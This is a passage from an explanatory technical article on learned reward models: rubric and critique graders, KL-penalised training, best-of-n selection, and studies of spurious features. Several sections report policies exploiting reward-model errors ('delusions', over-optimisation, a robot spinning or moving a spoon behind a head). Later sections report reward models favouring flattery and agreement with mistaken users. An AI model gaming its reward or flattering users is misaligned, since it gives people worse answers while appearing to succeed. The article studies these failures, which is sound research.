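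Designers also choose whether to score the whole answer or each step. Scoring the whole answer needs only one label, but the policy then has to learn which step was wrong. Step scores show where the mistake is, but they require many more labels and a rule for combining them. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is right penalises long answers, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60. Using the lowest probability avoids this but ignores the other mistakes.

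### Critiques before scores

A reward model can also keep its ordinary word-predicting layer and write out its judgement. *Large Reward Models* (2026) does this for robots. To judge progress between two frames, the model writes a short comparison of what physically changed and then outputs +1, −1 or 0, which a simple program reads as the reward. A companion model writes its reasoning and then a progress value between 0 and 1. Its training data contain both the reasoning and the value, and the loss is the sum of −log p over all the words in the sequence. The written reasoning makes a score easier to inspect, but it takes longer to produce than a single number, and the score can be wrong even when the explanation is plausible.

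*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese. The best model with a scalar output picked the better answer 78.1% of the time, and the best model trained to write judgements 78.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model only prompted to judge, reached 86.9%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most robust judges of legal answers. But much of their lead over scalar models probably comes from size. The best scalar model has 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored only 75.7%. The way the test was built may also favour general models. For questions with no checkable answer, a language model first scored the answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which a human annotator agreed with it. Reasoning before the verdict changed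 accuracy by less than two points for each of the five models tested, and lowered it for one. Access to a reference answer helped much more, raising the best result to 91.8%.

### Rubrics as rewards

A grader can also apply an expert's rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ask a language model whether an answer meets each criterion and compute

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

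They word faults as things to avoid, so that every weight is positive. The chest-pain answer earns 5 points for naming the heart as a possible cause. It misses 10 points because it doesn't send the man for emergency help, and 8 because it advises him to wait, so its reward is 5/23, or 0.22. Dividing by the total possible points keeps every reward between 0 and 1, but a 0.5 on an easy rubric still means something different from a 0.5 on a hard one. In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating.

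Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on HealthBench questions with this second version and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when people wrote the rubrics, 35.9% when a language model wrote them with a reference answer in view, and 32.0% when a language model wrote them without one. When trained on ratings from a grader with no rubric, it scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the grader could see the reference answer. So the reference answer accounts for much of the gain. But all of these rewards came from prompted language models rather than a trained scalar reward model.

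*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared checklist grades with scalar reward models as sources of training preferences. A large language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions, then graded answers against it, with small programs helping on items that code could check. The researchers used the grades to pick the better of two answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. They repeated the training with pairs ranked by two well-regarded scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the model scored 78.1 before this training, 84.1 after training with checklists, 83.5 with ArmoRM and 82.0 with Skywork. On IFEval, which checks constraints such as format, training with checklists raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while training with either scalar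 model lowered it to 76.0.

The title claims more than these results support. Skywork did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and most of the gains from checklists were on tests that resemble checklists. No expert wrote the checklists, and applying them took a lot of computation because the grader produced 25 scores for every item and averaged them. The result favours checklists when a request has explicit requirements, but doesn't show whether they are better for judging overall quality.

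*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where rubrics did worse than comparisons. Practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, sometimes by comparing two answers and sometimes by filling in an expert's rubric. The researchers had prompted a language model to write the answers at three levels of quality. Rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rankings from rubrics. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubrics 54.2%. Combining about 50 judgements per task probably turned this modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. The intended order also came from the researchers' own prompts, so a rubric that did not cover what those prompts changed would do badly on this test. Even so, comparisons took less than half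 as long as rubrics.

A weighted sum can also discard useful information. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that very different sets of verdicts can add up to the same reward, and that fixed weights don't reflect how well a criterion separates the answers being scored. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which an answer of quality q meets criterion j with probability σ(a_j(q − b_j)), where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. They base the reward on an estimate of q. This improved the trained model's score by an average of 1.7 points across four sets of tasks, a modest gain for the added complexity.

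The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that scalar rewards must fail in theory, because any fixed set of criteria misses some possible standard of quality. That argument applies equally to a rubric, which is also a fixed set of criteria that the formula reduces to one number before the policy trains on it. The advantage of a rubric is that an expert can read and correct it, but the grader's verdicts can still be wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one language model accepted and another rejected the same answer on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After rubric-based training, this happened on about 45% of them, and the more lenient model was from the same family as the training grader.

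### Making a few labels go further

Expert labels are expensive, but unlabelled recordings are often plentiful. *Semi-supervised learning* trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled data. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, using about 8,000 recorded episodes for each task. The reward model predicted from camera images whether the task was complete.

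In one version, the researchers labelled every frame of only 16 to 47 successful demonstrations per task. Training a network on these labels alone led to policies that sometimes did no better than policies that imitated the demonstrations. They then added the unlabelled episodes and labelled every frame in them as a failure. Some of those labels were wrong because some of the episodes had succeeded, but the resulting policies performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward.

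False labels can be tolerable when a network is trained with cross-entropy. Suppose 30% of the completed-task frames in the training loss are correctly labeled 1 and 70% are falsely labeled 0. The prediction that minimizes the loss is then 0.3 for these frames and 0 for ordinary failures. The scores for successes are too low, but they are still higher than the scores for failures. The extra episodes also contain many kinds of failure that successful demonstrations never show.

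Another version needed no frame labels, only 181 to 371 episodes known to have succeeded. The researchers guessed that success began at the same time in each episode, and labelled frames after that point 1 and all others 0. They split the data in half, trained a network on each half, and used each network to relabel the other half before training again. Because a network never labelled its own training data, it couldn't reinforce what it had memorised. After several rounds, the resulting policies were among the best of those trained without frame labels. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that 200 to 300 demonstrations can replace frame labels, while 20 to 50 may be enough if every frame is labelled.

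These counts understate the labels required. To choose among candidate reward models, the researchers also labelled 59 to 101 validation episodes per task, more than they used to train the frame-labelled version. The labels came from the simulator's exact reward, so they had none of the errors human labellers make.

Robotics teams now rely more on large pretrained models and on failures made from successful recordings. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several such systems. RoboReward changes the instruction for a video, so that a success at one task becomes a failure at another, and also cuts videos short. ReWiND plays part of a recording backwards, so the robot appears to undo its progress. The labels of these negative examples are known from how they were made, so there is no need to guess that everything unlabelled is a failure. But a reversed video may look quite unlike a real robot dropping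 a block, and the network learns only about the kinds of failure that someone thought to construct.

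## Using the predictions inside the training loop

A reward model can score an archive of old recordings, or it can score what the policy produces during training. In the second case, its parameters can stay frozen or be updated as experts add labels. These choices affect how far the scored behaviour can drift from the behaviour the experts labelled.

### Relabelling stored experience

A robotics laboratory usually has many more recordings than its staff could label. It can train a policy for a new task from them as follows:

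1. Store everything the robot does, whatever the task, in one archive.
2. Have experts label a small sample of the recordings for the new task.
3. Train a reward model on those labels.
4. Run the reward model over every stored frame and save its scores.
5. Train a policy on the scored recordings without moving the robot.
6. Run the finished policy on the robot and add the new recordings to the archive.

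Step 5 is *offline* (or *batch*) *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy learns only from stored experience. The archive doesn't change during training, so the policy can't produce new frames for the reward model to score, and engineers can inspect the scores before training the policy on them. The scored frames can still differ greatly from the labelled ones. If the experts labelled only attempts at stacking, the reward model still has to score the archive's recordings of lifting and random movement.

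### The reward-sketching study

Cabi and colleagues built their stacking robot this way. Their archive held over 400 hours of recordings. Of the roughly 37,900 episodes with coloured blocks, about 13,100 came from a simple program that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. Others came from people steering the arm by remote control and from earlier policies.

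An annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute by drawing progress curves over the videos. The annotators labeled 894 recordings for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth, about 2% to 3% of the recordings available for each task. The reward model then scored all the recordings, so an old recording of a lifting attempt could be given new scores and help to teach stacking without any new labels.

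The policy was trained alongside a second network, the *value network*, which estimates the return from taking an action in a given situation. Training moves each estimate towards the reward for the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next one. If the current frame scores 0.2 and the next situation has an estimated value of 10, the target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1. Training also shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values. Each training batch drew 75% of its data from the whole archive and 25% from recordings of the target task.

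In offline learning, a recording shows only what followed the action the robot took, but the value network also has to estimate what would have followed other actions. If it overestimates the value of one of those actions, the policy will learn to choose it, and no new experience can correct the mistake until the robot runs again.

The team tested the final policies on the real arm with ordinary blocks, with more varied objects and positions ("hard"), and with green objects absent from the training data ("unseen"). They also trained policies with parts of the method removed, keeping the reward model the same:

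| Policy training | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without the random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only recordings of the same task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Value network predicting only the average return | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

The full method, which used a value network that predicts the whole range of possible returns, lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 trials.

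Training only on recordings of the same task reduced the total from 35 successes in 60 trials to 1. Even with ten trials per condition, a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. It is also surprising, because those recordings were the most similar to the behaviour the policy was supposed to produce. Cabi and colleagues attribute the benefit of the full archive to its diversity. That fits the difficulty with untried actions, since varied recordings show the results of more actions. But the policies trained only on same-task recordings also had much less data, about 8,500 episodes for lifting and 10,300 for stacking, so the comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. The evidence that the random movements helped is weaker, because removing them reduced the total only from 35 successes to 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

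These results are for the last of several versions. Early reward models often gave high scores to undesired behaviour, which the team called "delusions", and the policies exploited these errors. An annotator then sketched some of the episodes that showed the delusion, and the team retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy. They typically repeated this cycle two or three times for each task. The first stacking policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. The archive also grew between versions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better reward model alone. Still, the team had to run the policies on the robot to find out which errors in the reward mattered.

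### Training online against a frozen reward model

A language model can write new answers cheaply, so it usually trains on its own fresh output:

1. Collect expert labels on answers from an earlier version of the model or from other models.
2. Train a reward model on them and freeze its parameters.
3. Have the policy write several answers to each prompt in a batch.
4. Score the answers with the reward model.
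5. Adjust the policy to make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
6. Return to step 3 with the adjusted policy.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) follows this sequence to train the large language model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. Its reward model first learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Then, if a prompt has a reference answer, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the reward model rates its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information, annotators mark whether each of two responses leaks private information and rate how strongly they prefer one over the other, from −2 to +2. The reward model learns to predict the leak labels and the average preference, then compares every pair of responses that the policy writes to the same prompt.

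A common way to carry out step 5 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average score of the answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If all four score 1, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

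During training, the reward model scores the output of a policy that changes with every update, while the labels it learned from stay the same. The policy's answers may resemble the labelled ones at the start and look quite different after a thousand updates, so good accuracy on held-out labels doesn't rule out problems later. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but cautions that this doesn't establish agreement with people on stories that a policy writes after training on a reward. Leike and colleagues cite early experiments in which policies learned to exploit frozen reward models. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the intended reward falls.

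### The KL penalty

The usual way to limit this drift is to charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally a copy of the language model made before reinforcement learning began. For a prompt x and an answer y, let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two:

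KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the expected learned reward minus a *KL penalty*:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weight β sets the price of moving away from the reference. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

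where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by an exponential of its score, and rescales. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

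The second term does not depend on the policy. The first term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint.

Suppose the man with chest pain could receive only three answers. Answer A, that he has pulled a muscle, has a reference probability of 0.5 and a score of 0. Answer B, to see a doctor tomorrow, has 0.4 and a score of 1. Answer C, to get emergency help now, has 0.1 and a score of 2. The solution for different values of β is:

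| β | A | B | C | Average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |

With a high β, the policy hardly changes and still tends to give bad advice. With a low β, it relies heavily on the reward model, which is dangerous if the scores are wrong. A fourth answer, for example, might be a string of medical-sounding nonsense with a reference probability of one in a million, which the reward model wrongly scores at 3. The best policy writes this answer about nine times in a million at β = 1, but 18% of the time at β = 0.1. In general, scoring an answer too high by e multiplies its odds against correctly scored answers by exp(e/β). If β is small enough, an error on text that the reference almost never writes can therefore dominate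 the policy's output, and such text is the least likely to have been in the labelled sample.

In this formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another whose scores are on a different scale.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and argues that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. In the expression for r above, Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation uses this to train the policy on experts' comparisons without a separate reward model.

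Engineers usually can't compute π* directly, because Z sums over every possible text. They approximate it with reinforcement learning, and how they train can affect the result. Some engineers periodically reset the reference to the current policy. According to the formula, k rounds of this are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets and a lower β gave equivalent learned reward, as predicted, but resets gave significantly higher true reward. So two policies can get equal scores from the reward model but differ in actual quality, and the formula alone can't predict which will be better.

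### Best-of-n selection

The simplest alternative leaves the language model unchanged. In *best-of-n* selection, the reference policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This needs no reinforcement learning, but the policy must generate n answers for every reply. Developers can also use it to prepare training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes sampling several responses from another language model for conversations in the training set and using a reward model to choose which one to keep.

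In the chest-pain example, best-of-16 selects answer C whenever it appears among the 16 draws, which happens 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Researchers often report the resulting distance from the reference as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 for n = 16 and only 3.17 for n = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this common formula can be far from the true value. The problem is easy to see with a model that has only two answers, each with a probability of 0.5. However large n gets, the most that selection can do is to choose the better answer every time, and that policy has a KL of log 2, or 0.69. The formula keeps growing with n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) accordingly uses it as an upper bound. For long texts, where the same answer rarely appears twice and ties are rare, it should be much closer.

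With best-of-n, the reward model always scores samples from the reference policy, so the scored answers don't drift as they do when the policy trains. The system can only select an answer that appears among the n draws, so selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. If the reference policy gives a nonsense answer once in a million samples, best-of-16 selects it at most 16 times in a million, however high its score. This limit helps much less with common errors. If the reward model overrates a flaw found in 10% of answers, at least one of 16 draws will contain the flaw 81% of the time.

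Best-of-n and the KL-penalised solution are generally different policies. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects them with a method that picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, the policy approaches the KL-penalised solution with β = λ as n grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Engineers can therefore approximate that solution without training the policy, although a small λ may require a very large n.

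### Alternating policy training with new labels

Instead of freezing the reward model, developers can keep updating it with labels on the policy's latest behaviour:

1. Train a first reward model on an initial set of labels.
2. Train the policy on its scores for a while.
3. Have experts label a sample of what the policy now does.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new labels together.
5. Return to step 2.

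The reward model still scores new behaviour, but it has been trained on labels from a recent version of the policy. The more the policy changes between rounds, the further the scored behaviour can move from the labelled behaviour. Leike and colleagues add that people watching the policy can notice and correct attempts to exploit the reward. However, experts have to be available throughout training, and their time is wasted if the sample they label misses the behaviour that is going wrong.

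Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Atari games and simulated robots worked this way. Cabi and colleagues also tried it on a real robot that had to insert a USB key into a computer port. They began with 100 sketched demonstrations and trained the policy from scratch, without the archive. While the robot practised, an annotator added about 65 more sketches. Within eight hours, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time, averaged over three runs. It needed far fewer labels than the stacking robot, but its task was also much narrower, with one kind of object and a gripper that started within a 6 cm cube. The experiment had no comparison run with a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show how much the extra sketches contributed.

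The same team used a slower version of this procedure to correct delusions, working in rounds and training offline within each one. In offline training, engineers can simply rescore the whole archive whenever the reward model changes. In online training, a value network may still contain estimates based on the old scores, and needs time to adjust.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that as NVIDIA's policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or less capable one. NVIDIA responded by building a larger reward model that can judge answers by written principles. After each round of training, the developers tested the policy for weaknesses and assembled data to address them. They could also change the principles between rounds without retraining the reward model. Changing the principles is quicker than collecting new labels, but it can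 only fix problems that the tests reveal and that the reward model can recognise from a written principle.

### Combining learned and programmatic rewards

Large language models now often train on both kinds of reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's October 2026 report on two open models, describes one recipe in detail. Super, the larger model, first learns from example answers. It then goes through a stage of reinforcement learning on a mix of many tasks, where it writes 16 answers to each prompt. The system sends each answer to the program or reward model responsible for that task.

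Where possible, a program supplies the reward. For 2,847 problems from programming competitions, it compiles the model's code, runs it on tests and gives 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. In later specialist training, a program also checks multiple-choice answers about videos and measures how accurately the model tracks an object from frame to frame. Mathematics and science questions have known answers, but another language model checks whether the response matches them, so the "verifiable" part of the recipe still depends partly on a neural network.

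To improve the quality of conversation, NVIDIA trains a separate copy of the model, called the alignment teacher, mainly on scores from a reward model. For each prompt, the reward model compares the copy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4 and averages its scores on several criteria. NVIDIA also rewards the copy for declining to answer when it is unsure and slightly penalizes long reasoning.

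Other specialist copies learn programming, scientific reasoning and visual tasks. A final stage trains one model to imitate each specialist on prompts from that specialist's field. The experts' preferences therefore reach the released model in three steps, each of which can introduce errors. The reward model imitates the experts, the alignment teacher learns from the reward model, and the released model imitates the alignment teacher.

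*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the series, describes the reward model's training in more detail. The data included HelpSteer3, the comparisons partly labelled by specialists, along with votes from a public chat website and machine-made safety examples. The reward model wrote out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them, and lost reward in proportion to how far its scores were from the human ones. When the policy trained on these scores, its reasoning quickly grew longer, although the reward model scored only the final answers. NVIDIA added a bonus for answers that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and reports that this cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

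The Nano report also describes a task where the program's check was incomplete. The model had to summarise a document in a prescribed data format. For simplicity, the program checked only whether the output matched the format exactly, so a false summary in the right format would have earned full reward. A reward model could have assessed the contents too, though it might have misjudged them.

Developers differ on when to use each reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describe training on human preferences in a separate stage after the programmatic rewards, whereas the newer recipe uses both from the start of reinforcement learning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides the tasks much as NVIDIA does. Fixed rules check logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model compares answers with a reference when no check exists. For science and mathematics, the paper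 reports that a model-based checker improved results by an average of 2.0% over a standard rule-based one. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two types of learned reward. It describes rules as precise but limited to what they can express, and reward models that write out their judgements as harder to exploit but less consistent.

Different kinds of task may not need different kinds of reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a language model on an equal mix of mathematics problems and chat requests, and used one learned reward model to score both. The language model kept its gains in mathematics and achieved most of the improvement in chat that training on chat alone had produced.

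## What it means for a learned reward to be grounded

Researchers use the word "grounded" for rewards in several unrelated ways. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a grounding function converts a person's feedback, such as the sentence "Do not go over the water", into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses the word for linking abstract symbols in a task description to situations in the environment. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) gives a model a grounding reward for pointing to the right objects in an image. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses it for rewards that come from real outcomes, such as a patient's physiological signals, instead of human judgement. That last definition excludes any reward model trained on expert labels.

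Someone who calls such a reward model grounded could be making any of three claims:

1. Its scores match the experts' labels on the kind of data they labelled.
2. Its scores depend on the features that the experts judged.
3. A policy trained on its scores does what the experts wanted.

The claim about features is closest to the ordinary meaning of "grounded", and it is the hardest to check. Suppose that in every labelled recording of a successful stack, the robot has let go of the green block and raised its open gripper. A network could match all the labels by detecting a raised, open gripper, without using the position of the blocks. A policy trained on the network's scores might still learn to stack, or it might only learn to raise its gripper.

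### A reward for missing goals

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a network that had learned a rule of this kind. Their first environment was a small grid in which an agent, shown as one square, moves towards a goal block. The block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The agent hides the block when it reaches it, so the program that computes the true reward finds the block in the image from before the move and checks whether the agent covers that square in the image from after the move.

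The researchers recorded an expert policy in this environment and trained a network to predict the exact reward from the two images, so the labels contained no human error.

Michaud and colleagues computed a *saliency map* to see which parts of the images the network used. For each pixel x_i, the map shows the size of the derivative ∂R/∂x_i, or how fast the predicted reward R changes as that pixel's brightness changes. Pixels in the image from after the move had a large effect, and those in the image from before it had very little. This was surprising, because finding the goal under the true rule requires the earlier image. They guessed that the network was using a simpler rule, which gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. The two rules always agree in the recordings, because a block can disappear only when the agent covers it.

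A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it computes, so the researchers tested their guess with *counterfactual inputs*. These are images edited by hand to show situations that never occur in the recordings:

| Edited image | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
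| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The outputs confirmed the guess. The network had matched the labels without learning what it means to reach a goal.

The researchers then built an environment with a goal in both corners, where the network's outputs were nearly always wrong. The network gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values when it didn't. Yet new policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. This happened because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and training needs only that difference. So a policy can do what the designers wanted even though its reward depends on the wrong feature.

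Michaud and colleagues also describe how adding an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it would break this reward. With no blocks in view, the network would output 1, so training would teach the agent to touch that object, and its true return would be 0. They didn't run this experiment, but the prediction follows from the first row of the table.

### The score display in Seaquest

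The same researchers trained reward networks on two Atari games, again with exact labels. Each network saw the last four frames and predicted whether the player had just scored. Single pixels mean little in these images, so the researchers made *occlusion maps* by blurring one region at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, the most important region was usually the ball, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, it was the score display. The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest does so immediately, so a network can detect a point by checking whether those pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work. Removing the displays left the Breakout network's outputs unchanged but made the Seaquest network's much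 noisier.

They then trained policies with and without the display on screen. The learned rewards came from networks that had trained with the display visible:

| Game and screen | Return when trained on the true reward | Return when trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
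| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The learned reward did worse than the true reward in every condition. In Seaquest, it achieved 41% of the true reward's return with the display and 58% without it, even though the network had lost its main source of information. In Breakout, where the network followed the ball, it achieved only 39% and 35%.

Removing the display also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display, so some of the change must come from the policies' own training. The figures also have no error bars. Still, they show that a saliency map can't predict how well a policy will do, and Michaud and colleagues conclude the same. They see saliency maps as a way to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs as a way to test them, and warn that neither is guaranteed to reveal a fault.

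### Causal confusion in robot tasks

Researchers call a feature *spurious* if it accompanies the right answer without causing it, and they call a model's reliance on such a feature *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in a model that is learning a reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. For each task, a program compared recordings by their true reward, and a network learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one:

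| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

For the feeding robot, let d be the spoon's distance in centimetres in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. A reward for closeness should be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In most of the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where d is positive and −d gives the same ranking. The network learned something close to −d. Both formulas give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, −|d| gives −10 and −d gives +10. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

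In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected accuracy at the moderate speeds in the recordings, but the arm could make the speed term enormous by spinning very fast.

The Reacher policy improved greatly when the network's input no longer included joint angles and speeds, which the true reward did not use. The same change did little for the feeding task, because the reward there should use the distance between spoon and mouth. So a reward model has to depend on the right feature and do so in the right way, including at values that were rare in the labelled data.

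A reward network can't score a feature that is missing from its input, so it puts too much weight on the features that remain. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the network's input, the feeding policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the input included the food.

The scratching task shows that complete information may not be enough either. The network's inputs contained enough information to determine whether a scratch had occurred, but the condition combined contact, movement since the last contact and a limit on force. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs did not solve the task. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers supplied a ready-made signal for "scratched". They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that held throughout a recording rather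 than a rule that combines many variables.

### Length, style and agreement in language models

For written answers, nobody can list all the features that experts judge, but researchers can change one feature and keep the rest as constant as possible. *DynaCF* (2026) does this by rewriting the preferred answer in a comparison to remove surface features such as formatting, length or tone, while keeping its content. If R is the reward model's score, the margins before and after rewriting are

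m = R(preferred answer) − R(other answer)

m′ = R(rewritten preferred answer) − R(other answer)

Suppose a well-formatted answer that tells a man with chest pain to go to hospital scores 2.0, and an answer that attributes the pain to a muscle scores 1.2. The margin m is 0.8. If the first answer is rewritten in plain text and then scores 0.9, the new margin m′ is −0.3. The margin has changed by 1.1 and the preference has flipped, although the medical advice is the same. When no valid rewrite exists, *DynaCF* sets the sensitivity to zero, so a low sensitivity can also mean that the pair could not be tested.

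In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to compare reward models with people. They had a language model rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had the model rewrite each result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Four reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. The models disagreed with the majority of three human judges about 39% of the time across all five features, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

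For lists, however, disagreement between the models and people was only about 15%, because people usually preferred the list too. A model's strong preference for a feature is evidence that the feature is spurious only if the experts would reject that preference. The evidence is much stronger for jargon and vagueness, where the models' preferences differed widely from people's.

The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one at the top of a widely used leaderboard. On school mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect solution with a correct one, and then with a much longer version of the correct one. The oldest model did no better than chance when both solutions were of ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct one when it was much longer, so its apparent accuracy on the long solutions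 depended on their length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, made the opposite mistake and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

Expressions of doubt also had a large effect. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then tested agreement with the user, using only questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. One model agreed with mistaken users 58% of the time and with correct users over 99% of the time, so simply penalising agreement would do harm as well as good. When the researchers tried to remove the signal for agreement from the models' internal activations, they couldn't reduce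 agreement with mistaken users without other losses, such as less agreement with users who were right.

The source of this dependence is less clear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that it comes from the labels. They took prompts in which the user held a false belief and, for each one, used reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. For those prompts, best-of-n selection chose agreement more often as n grew, and for the others it chose correction more often. Their mathematical analysis shows how labellers who preferred agreeing answers would produce such scores even with unlimited training data.

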